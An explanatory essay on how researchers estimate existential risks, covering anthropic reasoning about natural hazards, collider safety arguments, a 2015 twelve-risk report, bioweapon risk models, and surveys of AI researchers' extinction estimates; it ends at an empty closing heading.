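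The physicist Adrian Kent objected almost immediately, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005), that most of these disasters can destroy a planet only once it exists. An asteroid that passes through an empty region does no harm to a planet that forms there later. If the danger starts at formation, old and young planets have the same chance of surviving long enough to produce observers, so we can't infer the rate of disasters from the Earth's age. Kent is right about asteroids and strangelets, but vacuum decay would also prevent later planets from forming. Tegmark and Bostrom use the date argument mainly for vacuum decay in the extended version of their paper, where they thank Kent for spotting loopholes in an earlier draft.

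Tegmark and Bostrom also applied their result to particle accelerators. Physicists had argued that cosmic rays cause the same kinds of collision in nature at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do. Dividing Tegmark and Bostrom's limit of one in a billion per year by 1,000 gives an accelerator risk of at most one in a trillion per year. Kent replied that on the most cautious assumptions the factor is only ten, which would raise the limit to one in ten billion. He also doubted that one in a trillion was "reassuringly small" for a disaster that would kill six billion people and prevent all future generations.

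### The anthropic shadow

Scientists use craters and ash deposits to estimate how often asteroids hit and volcanoes erupt. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that these estimates are too low for the most destructive events. A very large recent impact would have prevented humans from existing, so nobody would be here to find its crater. They called this unobservable part of history the anthropic shadow.

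They illustrated the effect with an eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and leaves humanity a 10% chance of survival. If 1,000 planets face this risk, 500 have an eruption, and humans survive on 50 of those. Humans also survive on the 500 planets without an eruption, so 50 of the 550 planets with survivors, or one in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times as high as that history suggests. For an event that nobody could survive, the ratio is infinite, and they concluded that history offers no basis for confidence about such events.

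The anthropic shadow would matter most for hazards that scientists know mainly from Earth's geological record, such as supervolcanoes. It would matter less for asteroids, which astronomers can count with telescopes, and for exploding stars, which they can observe in other galaxies.

Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, thinks there is no such bias. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the factor of 5.5 answers the wrong question. It describes what survivors would typically find if the true risk were 50%. Scientists start with the record and want to know the risk. Suppose the record covers n periods and contains k eruptions, all of which humanity survived. Let P be the chance of an eruption in each period and Q the chance of surviving one. The probability of that record is proportional to

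P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k) × Q^k

Q^k doesn't depend on P, so it doesn't affect comparisons between possible values of P. The value of P that best explains the record is the observed frequency, k/n, just as it would be for a coin that landed heads k times in n tosses. Ćirković and colleagues are right that survivors tend to see fewer eruptions than average, but survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that these two effects cancel.

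The same reasoning applies to the survival limit. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed that humans had become observers and asked what the length of the record added. Thomas replies that becoming observers is also evidence of a low risk, even if it always takes 200,000 years, and that their original limit needs no correction. For vacuum decay, Thomas uses the 13.7 billion years in which it has not happened here. This gives an average time before decay of at least 4.5 billion years at the 95% level, a stronger limit than Tegmark and Bostrom's 2.5 billion.

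To defend this, Thomas imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history and whose existence doesn't depend on it. She could surely treat a long record without fatal eruptions as evidence that they are rare, and it is hard to see why a human who knows the same facts about eruptions should conclude otherwise. Philosophers disagree about whether one's own existence counts as evidence for worlds with more or fewer people, the issue behind Leslie's doomsday argument, and Thomas accepts that this reply depends on a disputed view of it. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he did not actively use such reasoning in his book, although some theories of it could pose problems for his claims.

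Who is right makes little difference to the limit on natural extinction risk. If Thomas is right, the limit doesn't change. If not, it weakens by less than a factor of two, unless observers could almost never have appeared early.

### Old hazards in a new civilisation

A more practical objection is that people no longer live as they did for most of those 200,000 years. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, argues that a hazard which hardly troubled hunter-gatherers could be disastrous for a society that depends on electricity and global trade. A solar storm like the one that disrupted telegraphs in 1859 happens perhaps once every 100 to 500 years. It would have done almost no harm in the Stone Age, but today it could damage power grids and satellites. A small asteroid that explodes in the air could be mistaken for a nuclear attack and start a war. Baum had previously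 found seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which such an object prompted some military reaction.

Much of Baum's case concerns the collapse of civilisation, which the survival limit was not meant to cover. Baum leaves open how likely humanity would be to recover from a collapse. Baum concedes part of the argument about extinction, agreeing that any undiscovered natural hazard that nobody could survive must be very rare.

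Pandemics are the most serious exception. David Manheim argued in 2018, as Baum reports, that a deadly disease could once have killed an isolated group without leaving archaeological traces. The same disease could now spread around the world by air travel, and factory farms give new ones more chances to emerge. Humanity could therefore have survived this long even if the risk is now high. Ord accepted much of this and did not count pandemics as natural risks in the survival argument, though he noted that medicine and quarantine also make people safer than their ancestors.

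Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had anticipated the problem and showed that the limit can still be useful. Suppose someone claims that natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year. For that to be true, modern conditions would need to have multiplied the old risk by at least 14 under the weakest limit, or 870 under the strongest, and the person would have to explain how. If modern conditions have more than doubled the risk, most of it now comes from human activity.

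The method is of little use for new risks. Ord told a radio interviewer that it works only for risks that have not changed over time (RNZ, *Toby Ord*). Civilisation is about 10,000 years old, and a risk of 2.3% per century would leave it a 10% chance of lasting that long. A risk of 60% per century would leave the same chance of surviving the roughly 250 years since industrialisation began. Nuclear weapons had existed for 77 years when Baum wrote, and a 3% risk of extinction every year would still have left a 10% chance of surviving that period, a limit too high to exclude almost any estimate that anyone believes.

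Ord acknowledged that this does not prove human-made risks are large, but there is no long record to show that they are small. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought they were probably larger than natural risks, and gave the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis, when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 caused extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their weakest upper limit on natural risk. But the one in 1,000 is only assumed, so the comparison rests on much weaker evidence than the limit does.

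### When the safety argument may be wrong

Every limit so far assumes that the reasoning behind it is sound. FHI researchers had raised this problem at the 2008 conference and set it out in a paper the same year. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion has estimated only P(X|A), the probability of X if A is true. The full probability is

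P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The second part covers the possibility of a mistake, and for very small risks it can be much larger than the first. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano said at FHI's conference that the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 10^−40. When the estimate is that small, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the physics or the calculation is wrong.

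An older machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, makes a good worked example. One analysis put the chance that it would produce a dangerous strangelet below two in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%. The total risk then depends on how likely disaster would be if the argument were wrong:

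| P(X\|not A) | P(X), per year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 5 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 2 in a billion |

In the top row the risk is 1,500 times the published figure. In the bottom row the correction makes no noticeable difference.

Error rates in science and medicine give some evidence of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. An argument can also fail because its model or theory is wrong, even if the arithmetic is right. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of four to eight megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin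 calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it.

Ord and colleagues warned that experts can get arguments about the end of the world wrong, and they gave the collider's safety case as an example. It had relied on the Earth's survival without allowing for a selection effect, which Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out after the collider had been running for five years. If Thomas is right, the mistake was in Tegmark and Bostrom's correction rather than the omission, but experts had still got something wrong.

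P(X|not A) is much harder to estimate, as they admit. It is the probability of disaster that someone should assign after learning that the main argument fails, but not how it fails. Most errors are harmless. A misplaced decimal in a safety report doesn't make a collider dangerous, so anyone who counts such slips when estimating P(not A) should use a lower value for P(X|not A). Combining an error rate that includes trivial mistakes with a chance of disaster that fits only fundamental ones would exaggerate the risk.

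The most useful approach is to find a second, independent argument. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano did this for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black hole would evaporate almost at once. If that was wrong, black holes made by cosmic rays should keep their electric charge and stop inside the Earth, so they would already have damaged it. If that was wrong too, cosmic rays would have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars long ago, yet astronomers still see old ones. Each argument helps to estimate the danger if the previous one fails. Some doubt always remains because all three could share a mistake, and researchers can only use their judgement to decide how likely that is.

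Ord and colleagues showed how much could depend on that judgement. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, the probability of a disaster that put 6.5 billion people at risk had to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|not A), the probability of disaster given a flawed argument, had to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument. A physicist could reply that 0.15% is already high for an event with no confirmed mechanism, and the formula cannot settle that disagreement.

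The authors argue that the same reasoning doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. With no plausible mechanism, not dropping it is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. The authors also apply the correction to their own method. If there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong and reported risks should be taken at face value, a risk they would raise from one in a billion to one in a million still rises to about one in ten million.

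The correction matters little for large estimates, where an error might change 10% to 10.001%, but it can matter for the survival limit. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument is unsound, perhaps because modern life has made people far more vulnerable than they seem, and that the natural risk would then be 1 in 10,000 a year. That adds 1 in a million to the annual risk and raises the strongest limit from 1 in 870,000 to about 1 in 470,000, which is still only about 0.02% per century.

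## The twelve-risk report of 2015 and the bioweapon models of 2017

Humanity's long survival is a poor guide to the dangers people have recently created, so FHI researchers needed other ways to estimate them. Two publications between the 2008 survey and Ord's book show how much the estimates depend on the method. The 2015 report collected existing estimates for twelve risks. The 2017 paper estimated the risk of extinction from biological weapons in three ways, and the highest estimate was more than 10,000 times the lowest.

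### Infinite impact

Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong wrote *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015) for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Stockholm organisation that tries to raise awareness of the greatest threats to humanity. Pamlin managed the project for the foundation, and Armstrong was a research fellow at FHI. They used "infinite impact" for outcomes in which all human life ends, or civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers. Bostrom's idea of existential risk partly inspired the category, but they included only dangers that people can do something about, so they left out vacuum decay and nearby gamma-ray bursts (violent explosions in space).

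They chose the word "infinite" because ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't work when nobody is left to value anything, though they conceded that nothing real can be infinite. For readers who needed a finite figure, they suggested $86 sextillion, or 86 followed by 21 zeros. Taken literally, an infinite loss would make their probabilities useless for setting priorities. Any chance above zero multiplied by infinity is infinity, so a supervolcano would matter as much as a nuclear war.

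Pamlin and Armstrong thought none of the twelve dangers was likely to cause an infinite impact directly, so they defined a lower level, the "infinite impact threshold", at which the damage could set off a collapse of civilisation that might become permanent. Experts tentatively suggested setting it at the fairly quick death of two billion people. But the authors did not always count deaths. Their test when explaining why they left some risks out is two billion people "negatively affected", and for ecological catastrophe it is two billion suffering. These tests are much easier to meet, since by the authors' own count about two billion people already lived in poverty.

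### Figures for twelve risks

According to the credits, Armstrong wrote the descriptions of the twelve risks and Pamlin wrote the rest, including the chapter on probabilities. That chapter gathers the best estimates the authors could find, from careful calculations for asteroids to "guesstimates by interested experts" for AI. In the executive summary, the authors call them all "placeholder estimates", which the project would later improve with expert elicitation, simulations and fault trees (diagrams that trace a disaster back to the failures that could combine to cause it).

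The last column of the table, calculated from Pamlin and Armstrong's figures, shows the chance that a disaster leads to an infinite impact once it has crossed the threshold.

| Risk | Period | Threshold | Infinite impact | Infinite impact, given threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme climate change | 200 years | 5% | 0.01% | 1 in 500 |
| Nuclear war | 100 years | 5% | 0.005% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Global pandemic | 100 years | 5% | 0.0001% | 1 in 50,000 |
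| Ecological catastrophe | 100 years | 0.5% | Not available | Unknown |
| Global system collapse | 100 years | Not available | Not available | Unknown |
| Major asteroid impact | 100 years | 0.01% | 0.00013% | 1 in 77 |
| Supervolcano | 100 years | 0.002% | 0.00003% | 1 in 67 |
| Synthetic biology | 100 years | 1% | 0.01% | 1 in 100 |
| Nanotechnology | 100 years | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |
| Artificial intelligence | 100 years | 0–10% | 0–10% | Same range |
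| Unknown consequences | 100 years | 5% | 0.1% | 1 in 50 |
| Future bad global governance | 100 years | Not available | Not available | Unknown |

The estimate for climate change covers a longer period because the effects can lag decades behind the emissions that cause them. A 5% risk over 200 years averages about 2.5% per century, but most of it would probably fall in the second century.

AI is the only risk with a range. Pamlin and Armstrong called it the risk "where least is known", and gave it the same range at both levels because most experts assumed that an AI able to cross the threshold could also cause an infinite impact. The other eight figures for infinite impact add up to about 0.14%, and the top of the AI range is more than 70 times that. The total therefore ranges from about 0.14% to a little over 10%, depending on the figure used for AI.

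That sum also leaves out the three risks that have no figure for infinite impact, which amounts to treating their probability as zero. Pamlin and Armstrong warned that people often make this mistake in planning when nobody gives an estimate.

The endnotes list sources for most of the figures, but the authors do not show how they got from the sources to the numbers. For AI they cite the 2008 survey and a 2013 blog post, including its comments. They also cite the survey for synthetic biology and nanotechnology, but its median estimates were 2% for extinction by an engineered pandemic and 5% for extinction by nanotech weapons. The table gives 0.01% for each risk, which is 200 times lower than the survey's pandemic estimate and 500 times lower than its nanotech estimate, even though infinite impact is a wider category than extinction. The survey is the only source cited for unknown consequences,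 and it had no question about them. The list of sources for supervolcanoes is blank.

The pandemic row is the most surprising. Pamlin and Armstrong explained its low final figure by noting that disease leaves buildings, machines and most of the natural world intact, so survivors could rebuild more easily than after a nuclear war. This is a good reason for a lower figure, but 1 in 50,000 is a very confident judgement about what would follow the death of two billion people.

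### Three estimates for biological weapons

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of FHI, examined whether preventing extinction by biological weapons is worth the cost. FHI announced the results as "rough initial estimates".

One estimate required almost no calculation. They used the 2008 survey's medians for extinction by pandemic, 0.05% for natural and 2% for engineered, as the ends of a range for the coming century. The survey stopped at 2100, which makes little difference. The use of a figure for natural disease as the lower end of a range for biological weapons is stranger. They chose the survey because it asked about extinction directly, but warned that the answers were probably "highly subjective and unreliable".

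For a more objective figure they turned to accidents and misuse in laboratories, using a chain of conditional probabilities. When a disaster needs several steps, its probability is the chance of the first step, multiplied by the chance of each later step given the ones before it. This chain has two steps:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(pandemic) × P(existential catastrophe | pandemic)

In 2015 the consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated that accidents in American research on potential pandemic pathogens had a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year of causing a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this estimate to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four, assuming that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States. This gave a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. They assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would cause an existential catastrophe.

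The result depends heavily on that last assumption, which they called "somewhat arbitrary" and deliberately cautious. At the top of their range, this research would be more likely than not to cause a pandemic within a century. Multiplying by 1 in 10,000 gives an existential risk of 0.008%. Using 1 in 100 instead would have given 0.8%, not far below the survey's 2%. Beard and colleagues warn that models like this are clear but not objective.

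The remaining estimates, for terrorism and war, come from a power law fitted to past casualties. All the results, converted to a single scale, are:

| Source of the estimate | Risk per year | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey, natural pandemic | 5 in a million | 0.05% |
| 2008 survey, engineered pandemic | 200 in a million | 2% |
| Laboratory chain, low | 0.016 in a million | 0.00016% |
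| Laboratory chain, high | 0.8 in a million | 0.008% |
| Power law, terrorism | 1.4 in a million | 0.014% |
| Power law, war | 0.5 in a million | 0.005% |

The highest figure is 12,500 times the lowest, partly because the methods cover different things. The laboratory chain covers one kind of research, and the power law covers attacks and wars like those of the past. Survey respondents could consider any engineered pandemic, made with any technology available by 2100. But adding the high laboratory figure to both power-law figures gives 0.027%, and the survey's 2% is about 74 times that. The rest of the gap could reflect what respondents expected from future biotechnology or the survey's biases, and the published answers do not show which.

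Later estimates have mostly stayed close to the survey's. Ord's estimate of one in thirty for engineered pandemics is higher than any figure in the table. According to the sceptical blog post *Exaggerating the risks part 13 Ord on biorisk*, many leading effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources) put existential risk from biology at 1.0% to 3.3% by 2100. The blogger thinks this is a bit too high.

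### From small attacks to very large ones

A power law describes how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. In the version that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used, the share of attacks that kill more than x people is

x^(−α)

where α is a number that researchers estimate from past events. Earlier work on chemical and biological terrorism had put it at about 0.5. Multiplying the deaths by ten then makes an attack about three times rarer (10^0.5 is 3.16), whether the step is from one death to ten or from one million to ten million. Researchers can therefore measure the pattern in small, common events and extend it to sizes that nobody has seen. The rule also implies that the rarest attacks cause most of the deaths, because each step up in size makes attacks ten times deadlier but only three times rarer.

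The formula implies that about one attack in 71,000 would kill more than five billion people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that such an attack would eventually lead to extinction, for example through the breakdown of society. These assumptions give the 1.4 in a million for terrorism. For war, they used data on 97 wars between 1820 and 1997, with α at 0.41, which implies that about one war in 10,000 would kill more than five billion people. They assumed a new war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons would cause the deaths, and the same 10% chance of extinction.

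The terrorism estimate extends the pattern a very long way, to five billion deaths. Only one of the 42 incidents in the record they used for the frequency of bioterrorism killed anyone. That was the posting of anthrax letters in the United States in 2001, which killed five people. The formula also assumes that every attack kills someone, so one attack a year is too high a rate to use in it. Small errors in α also change the result a lot when the pattern is extended this far. The estimate would be about nine times lower with α at 0.6, and about nine times higher with α at 0.4.

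A deeper problem is that the largest attack would work differently from the small ones. A contaminated letter harms people who come into contact with it, whereas a biological attack could hardly kill billions unless the disease spread from person to person around the world. There is no particular reason for a pattern in the small attacks to continue into attacks of that kind, and the number of past letters is very weak evidence of how often they will happen.

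The pattern must also break down somewhere because an attack cannot kill more people than exist. According to the formula, about 85% of attacks that kill more than five billion people would kill more than seven billion, roughly the world's population when the paper appeared. Either the pattern fails before that size, or most of these attacks would kill everyone and the 10% chance of extinction is much too low. The choice of curve is also an assumption, and Beard and colleagues mention a model of influenza deaths that uses an exponential distribution, in which the probability of very large events falls much faster.

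The true risk could also be higher than the power law implies. Millett and Snyder-Beattie called their models conservative because past attacks reflect past technology, and they expected the main danger to come from biotechnology becoming cheaper and easier to use. In support, they cited Rees as giving humanity about a 50% chance of extinction, a common misreading of his figure, which was about civilisation.

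### From a survey median to a price

Millett and Snyder-Beattie used these probabilities to calculate the cost of saving one year of life:

cost per life-year = C / (N × L × R)

Here C is the cost of a programme, N the expected number of disasters in a century, L the life-years lost in each, and R the share of the risk that the programme removes. They set C at $250 billion, their estimate of what it would cost over a century to bring the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards. For L they used 10^16 life-years, assuming that ten billion people would otherwise be alive at any time for the next 1.6 million years. They assumed R was 1%.

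For N they used the median answer from the informal survey, 2%, unchanged. The denominator is then 0.02 × 10^16 × 0.01, or two trillion life-years, and the cost per life-year is 12.5 cents. FHI's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risk* (2017), the agenda for an event alongside that December's Biological Weapons Convention meeting in Geneva, lists a talk by Snyder-Beattie with the same title as the journal article.

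If all future lives count equally, the choice of estimate hardly matters. Even the lowest estimate gives a cost of about $1,600 per life-year, while using the same programme to prevent smaller biological attacks would cost at least $250,000 per life-year. The choice matters much more to a government concerned mainly with people alive now or in the near future. For this case, Millett and Snyder-Beattie applied a discount rate, which gives later benefits less weight.

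| Source of N | No discounting | 1% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey | $0.13–$5 | $770–$30,000 | $1,300–$52,000 |
| Laboratory chain | $31–$1,600 | $190,000–$9.7 million | $330,000–$16 million |
| Power law | $18–$50 | $110,000–$310,000 | $190,000–$500,000 |

Rich countries are typically willing to spend up to $100,000 on health care for each year of healthy life gained. With discounting, only the survey's figures meet that standard. The authors acknowledged that, on their other estimates, ordinary health care would be a better use of money.

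The paper arguably overstates the cost under the power-law model. It treats terrorism and war as the two ends of a range, but they are separate dangers, so their risks should be added together. Adding them lowers the cost to about $80,000 at a 1% discount rate, just within the standard, and to about $140,000 at 5%. The comparison with health care also depends on the programme's $250 billion cost and the assumed 1% reduction in risk. A programme that achieved the same reduction for half the money would halve every cost in the table.

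An average of the estimates still depends on the survey. Suppose someone gives the survey's 2% a weight of one-tenth and the combined power-law figure of 0.019% a weight of nine-tenths. The average is about 0.22% per century, and more than 90% of it comes from the survey. Although this person mostly distrusts the survey's figure, the programme would then cost about $12,000 per life-year at a 5% discount rate, which is well within the health-care standard.

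## FHI's surveys of AI researchers

Pamlin and Armstrong could give only a wide range for the risk from AI. FHI researchers had meanwhile begun to ask people who work on AI when machines would match humans at most kinds of work, and how that would turn out. The idea dated back to at least the early 1970s, when the computer scientist Donald Michie polled 67 British and American colleagues. About half of those who answered a question on an eventual machine "takeover" thought the risk negligible, and most of the others thought it substantial.

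### Four groups of experts, 2012–13

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) recounts that story before describing a questionnaire that Bostrom and Vincent Müller, a philosopher at FHI, sent to 549 people in 2012 and 2013. Some of those people had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller organised, and many of that group doubted bold claims about progress. Others had come to two Oxford conferences in December 2012 on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Müller and Bostrom also wrote to members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and to 100 of the most cited living authors in the field.

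The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that one would exist, assuming no major disruption to science. The medians were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Assuming such a machine would exist at some point, respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". In the table, the years are medians and the last two columns are means.

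| Group | Replies | Response rate | Year for a 50% chance | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| General AI conferences | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek association | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 13% | 6% |
| Most cited authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 13% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom added the last two columns together and reported a chance of about one in three that the outcome would be bad or extremely bad. Only the 18% for an extremely bad outcome refers to existential catastrophe, and that figure depends heavily on who replied. Conference attendees supplied 115 of the 170 replies, and their average for an extremely bad outcome was about 22%, compared with 7% for the Greek researchers and the most cited authors combined. If these two technical groups had replied at the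 same rate as the conference attendees, the overall figure would have been much lower.

Their abstract also applies the one-in-three estimate to superintelligence, meaning machines far better than people at almost everything. But the question was about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that merely match a typical worker. Most respondents expected this to lead to superintelligence, and their median estimate of the chance that it would do so within 30 years was 75%. The most cited authors put that chance at only 50%, so some of them were probably judging a technology less capable than superintelligence.

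When Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which respondents would be 90% sure that high-level machine intelligence would exist, 28 people ticked "never". The median answer of 2075 leaves them out. Counting "never" as later than any year would make the median later.

People who thought the whole subject confused may not have replied. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." They followed up with 28 people who had not replied, and three answered. Two of the three expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their group did, but three people are too few to show whether non-respondents differed from respondents. Müller and Bostrom said they wanted to gauge opinion and were not offering well-founded predictions.

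### Tasks and occupations in 2016

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the next survey in 2016 with co-authors including FHI researchers. They invited researchers who had published papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. This was a better sample for the purpose because nobody was invited for having attended an event about the future of AI.

Grace's surveys also set a higher bar for high-level machine intelligence, requiring that unaided machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Machines could meet Müller and Bostrom's definition decades earlier, so the difference between that survey's 2040 date and Grace's dates doesn't measure a change of opinion.

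*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2016 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. Others in the same survey were asked about every occupation instead of every task, and they gave 2136, which is 75 years later. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. On the face of it, the two groups were dating nearly the same event.

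Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, which has appeared each time they have run the survey. People who answer about occupations first consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and then name one they expect to be among the last automated. Thinking about such a hard case may make full automation seem remote. Only the people who answer about tasks are told to assume that science continues without major disruption, which would make their dates earlier. Neither explanation obviously accounts for a gap of 75 years, and anyone who quotes only 2061 is choosing the earlier of two answers. Ord later drew on the survey when he estimated an even chance of such machines within a century, and he based his one in ten estimate of existential risk from AI partly on that figure.

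The median respondent in 2016 gave a 20% chance that the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence would be extremely good and a 5% chance that they would be extremely bad (the survey's example was human extinction).

### Earlier dates, steady risk

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, and 738 people took part. After ChatGPT came out, it ran the survey again in October 2023, inviting authors from six publication venues, and 2,778 replied.

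| Survey | 50% chance, every task | 50% chance, every occupation | Extremely bad outcome, median | Extremely bad outcome, mean | Share giving it at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 5% | n/a | n/a |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The predicted date for machines being able to do every task hardly moved in six years, then came forward by 13 years in little more than one. The larger sample doesn't explain the change, since authors from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as those from the added conferences. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% and the mean fell, even though the earlier dates would leave less time to make the machines safe.

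These means are the right figures to compare with Müller and Bostrom's 18%, which was also a mean. The 2023 mean of 9% is close to the 8% from the most cited authors they surveyed, which suggests that the high overall figure in 2012–13 came mostly from the conference audiences. The 5% median is less consistent across surveys than the table implies. Grace and colleagues cite another survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors, from 2019, in which the median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%.

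### What the 5% means

In January 2024, Grace and colleagues reported that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The range covers four differently worded questions. All respondents got a question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, plus one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

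| What respondents judged in 2023 | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |

The median in the last row is twice that in the second, although it should not be higher, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction. Naming a cause may have raised the answers, much like the unpacking bias that Sandberg and Bostrom suspected in 2008. But the doubling exaggerates the difference, because people tend to answer in round numbers and few choose anything between 5% and 10%. The median is 5% when 47% of a group answers 10% or more, but 10% when 51% does.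 A gap of four percentage points between random groups of this size could be partly chance, although the 2022 survey had the same pattern of medians.

A median also doesn't measure how much people disagree. If 49 people out of 100 answer 0%, two answer 5% and 49 answer 50%, the median is 5%, though only two people gave that answer. The real answers were less extreme but still very spread out. For the question with 1,321 answers, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2%, more than three times the median. Many individuals were also unsure. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

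Newspapers often shorten the result to a 5% chance of extinction, which omits disempowerment, a wider category close to Ord's existential catastrophe. Only one of the four wordings has a time limit. Grace concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, that respondents may have had literal extinction in mind only a small part of the time. Some wrote about other disasters in their comments.

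The forecast dates are just as sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues gave some respondents a probability and asked for the year, and gave others a number of years and asked for the probability. In 2023, respondents who supplied years put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while the answers of those who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

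A more worrying result comes from a different study, in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Some first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and were asked to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower than the others' by a factor of nearly a million. If AI researchers are as suggestible, 5% may be little more than a small number people give when asked for a percentage. Grace doubts this, because someone who means one in a million would more naturally type 0% or 1%. Grace also notes that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, and had presumably met other small probabilities, gave similar or somewhat higher figures. That is decent evidence against a huge error, but nobody seems to have tested AI researchers with the lightning example and the "1 in X" format.

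### Who answered, and who didn't

About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. He objected that many of the questions took the viewpoint of people who already fear extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics declined, the results would overstate how worried the field is.

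Nonresponse could in principle cause a large error. If only a quarter of the people who didn't respond would have given extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, the share among everyone invited would be about 28%, not 47%.

Grace has several reasons to think the bias is much smaller. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. Of those who answered any questions, 95% finished the survey, so few people quit when extinction came up. Only about one in ten had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The strongest reason is that people who had given those effects little or no thought had the same 5% median as everyone else, so AI safety enthusiasts can't have produced that figure.

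This shows that the 5% isn't confined to a worried minority, though sceptics like Dietterich may still stay away because they have thought about the subject and dislike how others discuss it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn them. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations.

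Researchers at University College London polled more than 4,200 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and got a very different impression. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 9% saw more risks, and just 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry. The two surveys are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which 86% of Grace's 2023 respondents thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. The London poll also had a response rate of only 4%, by Grace's account, so it is no less likely to underrepresent either sceptics or worried researchers.

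### The forecasts since 2023

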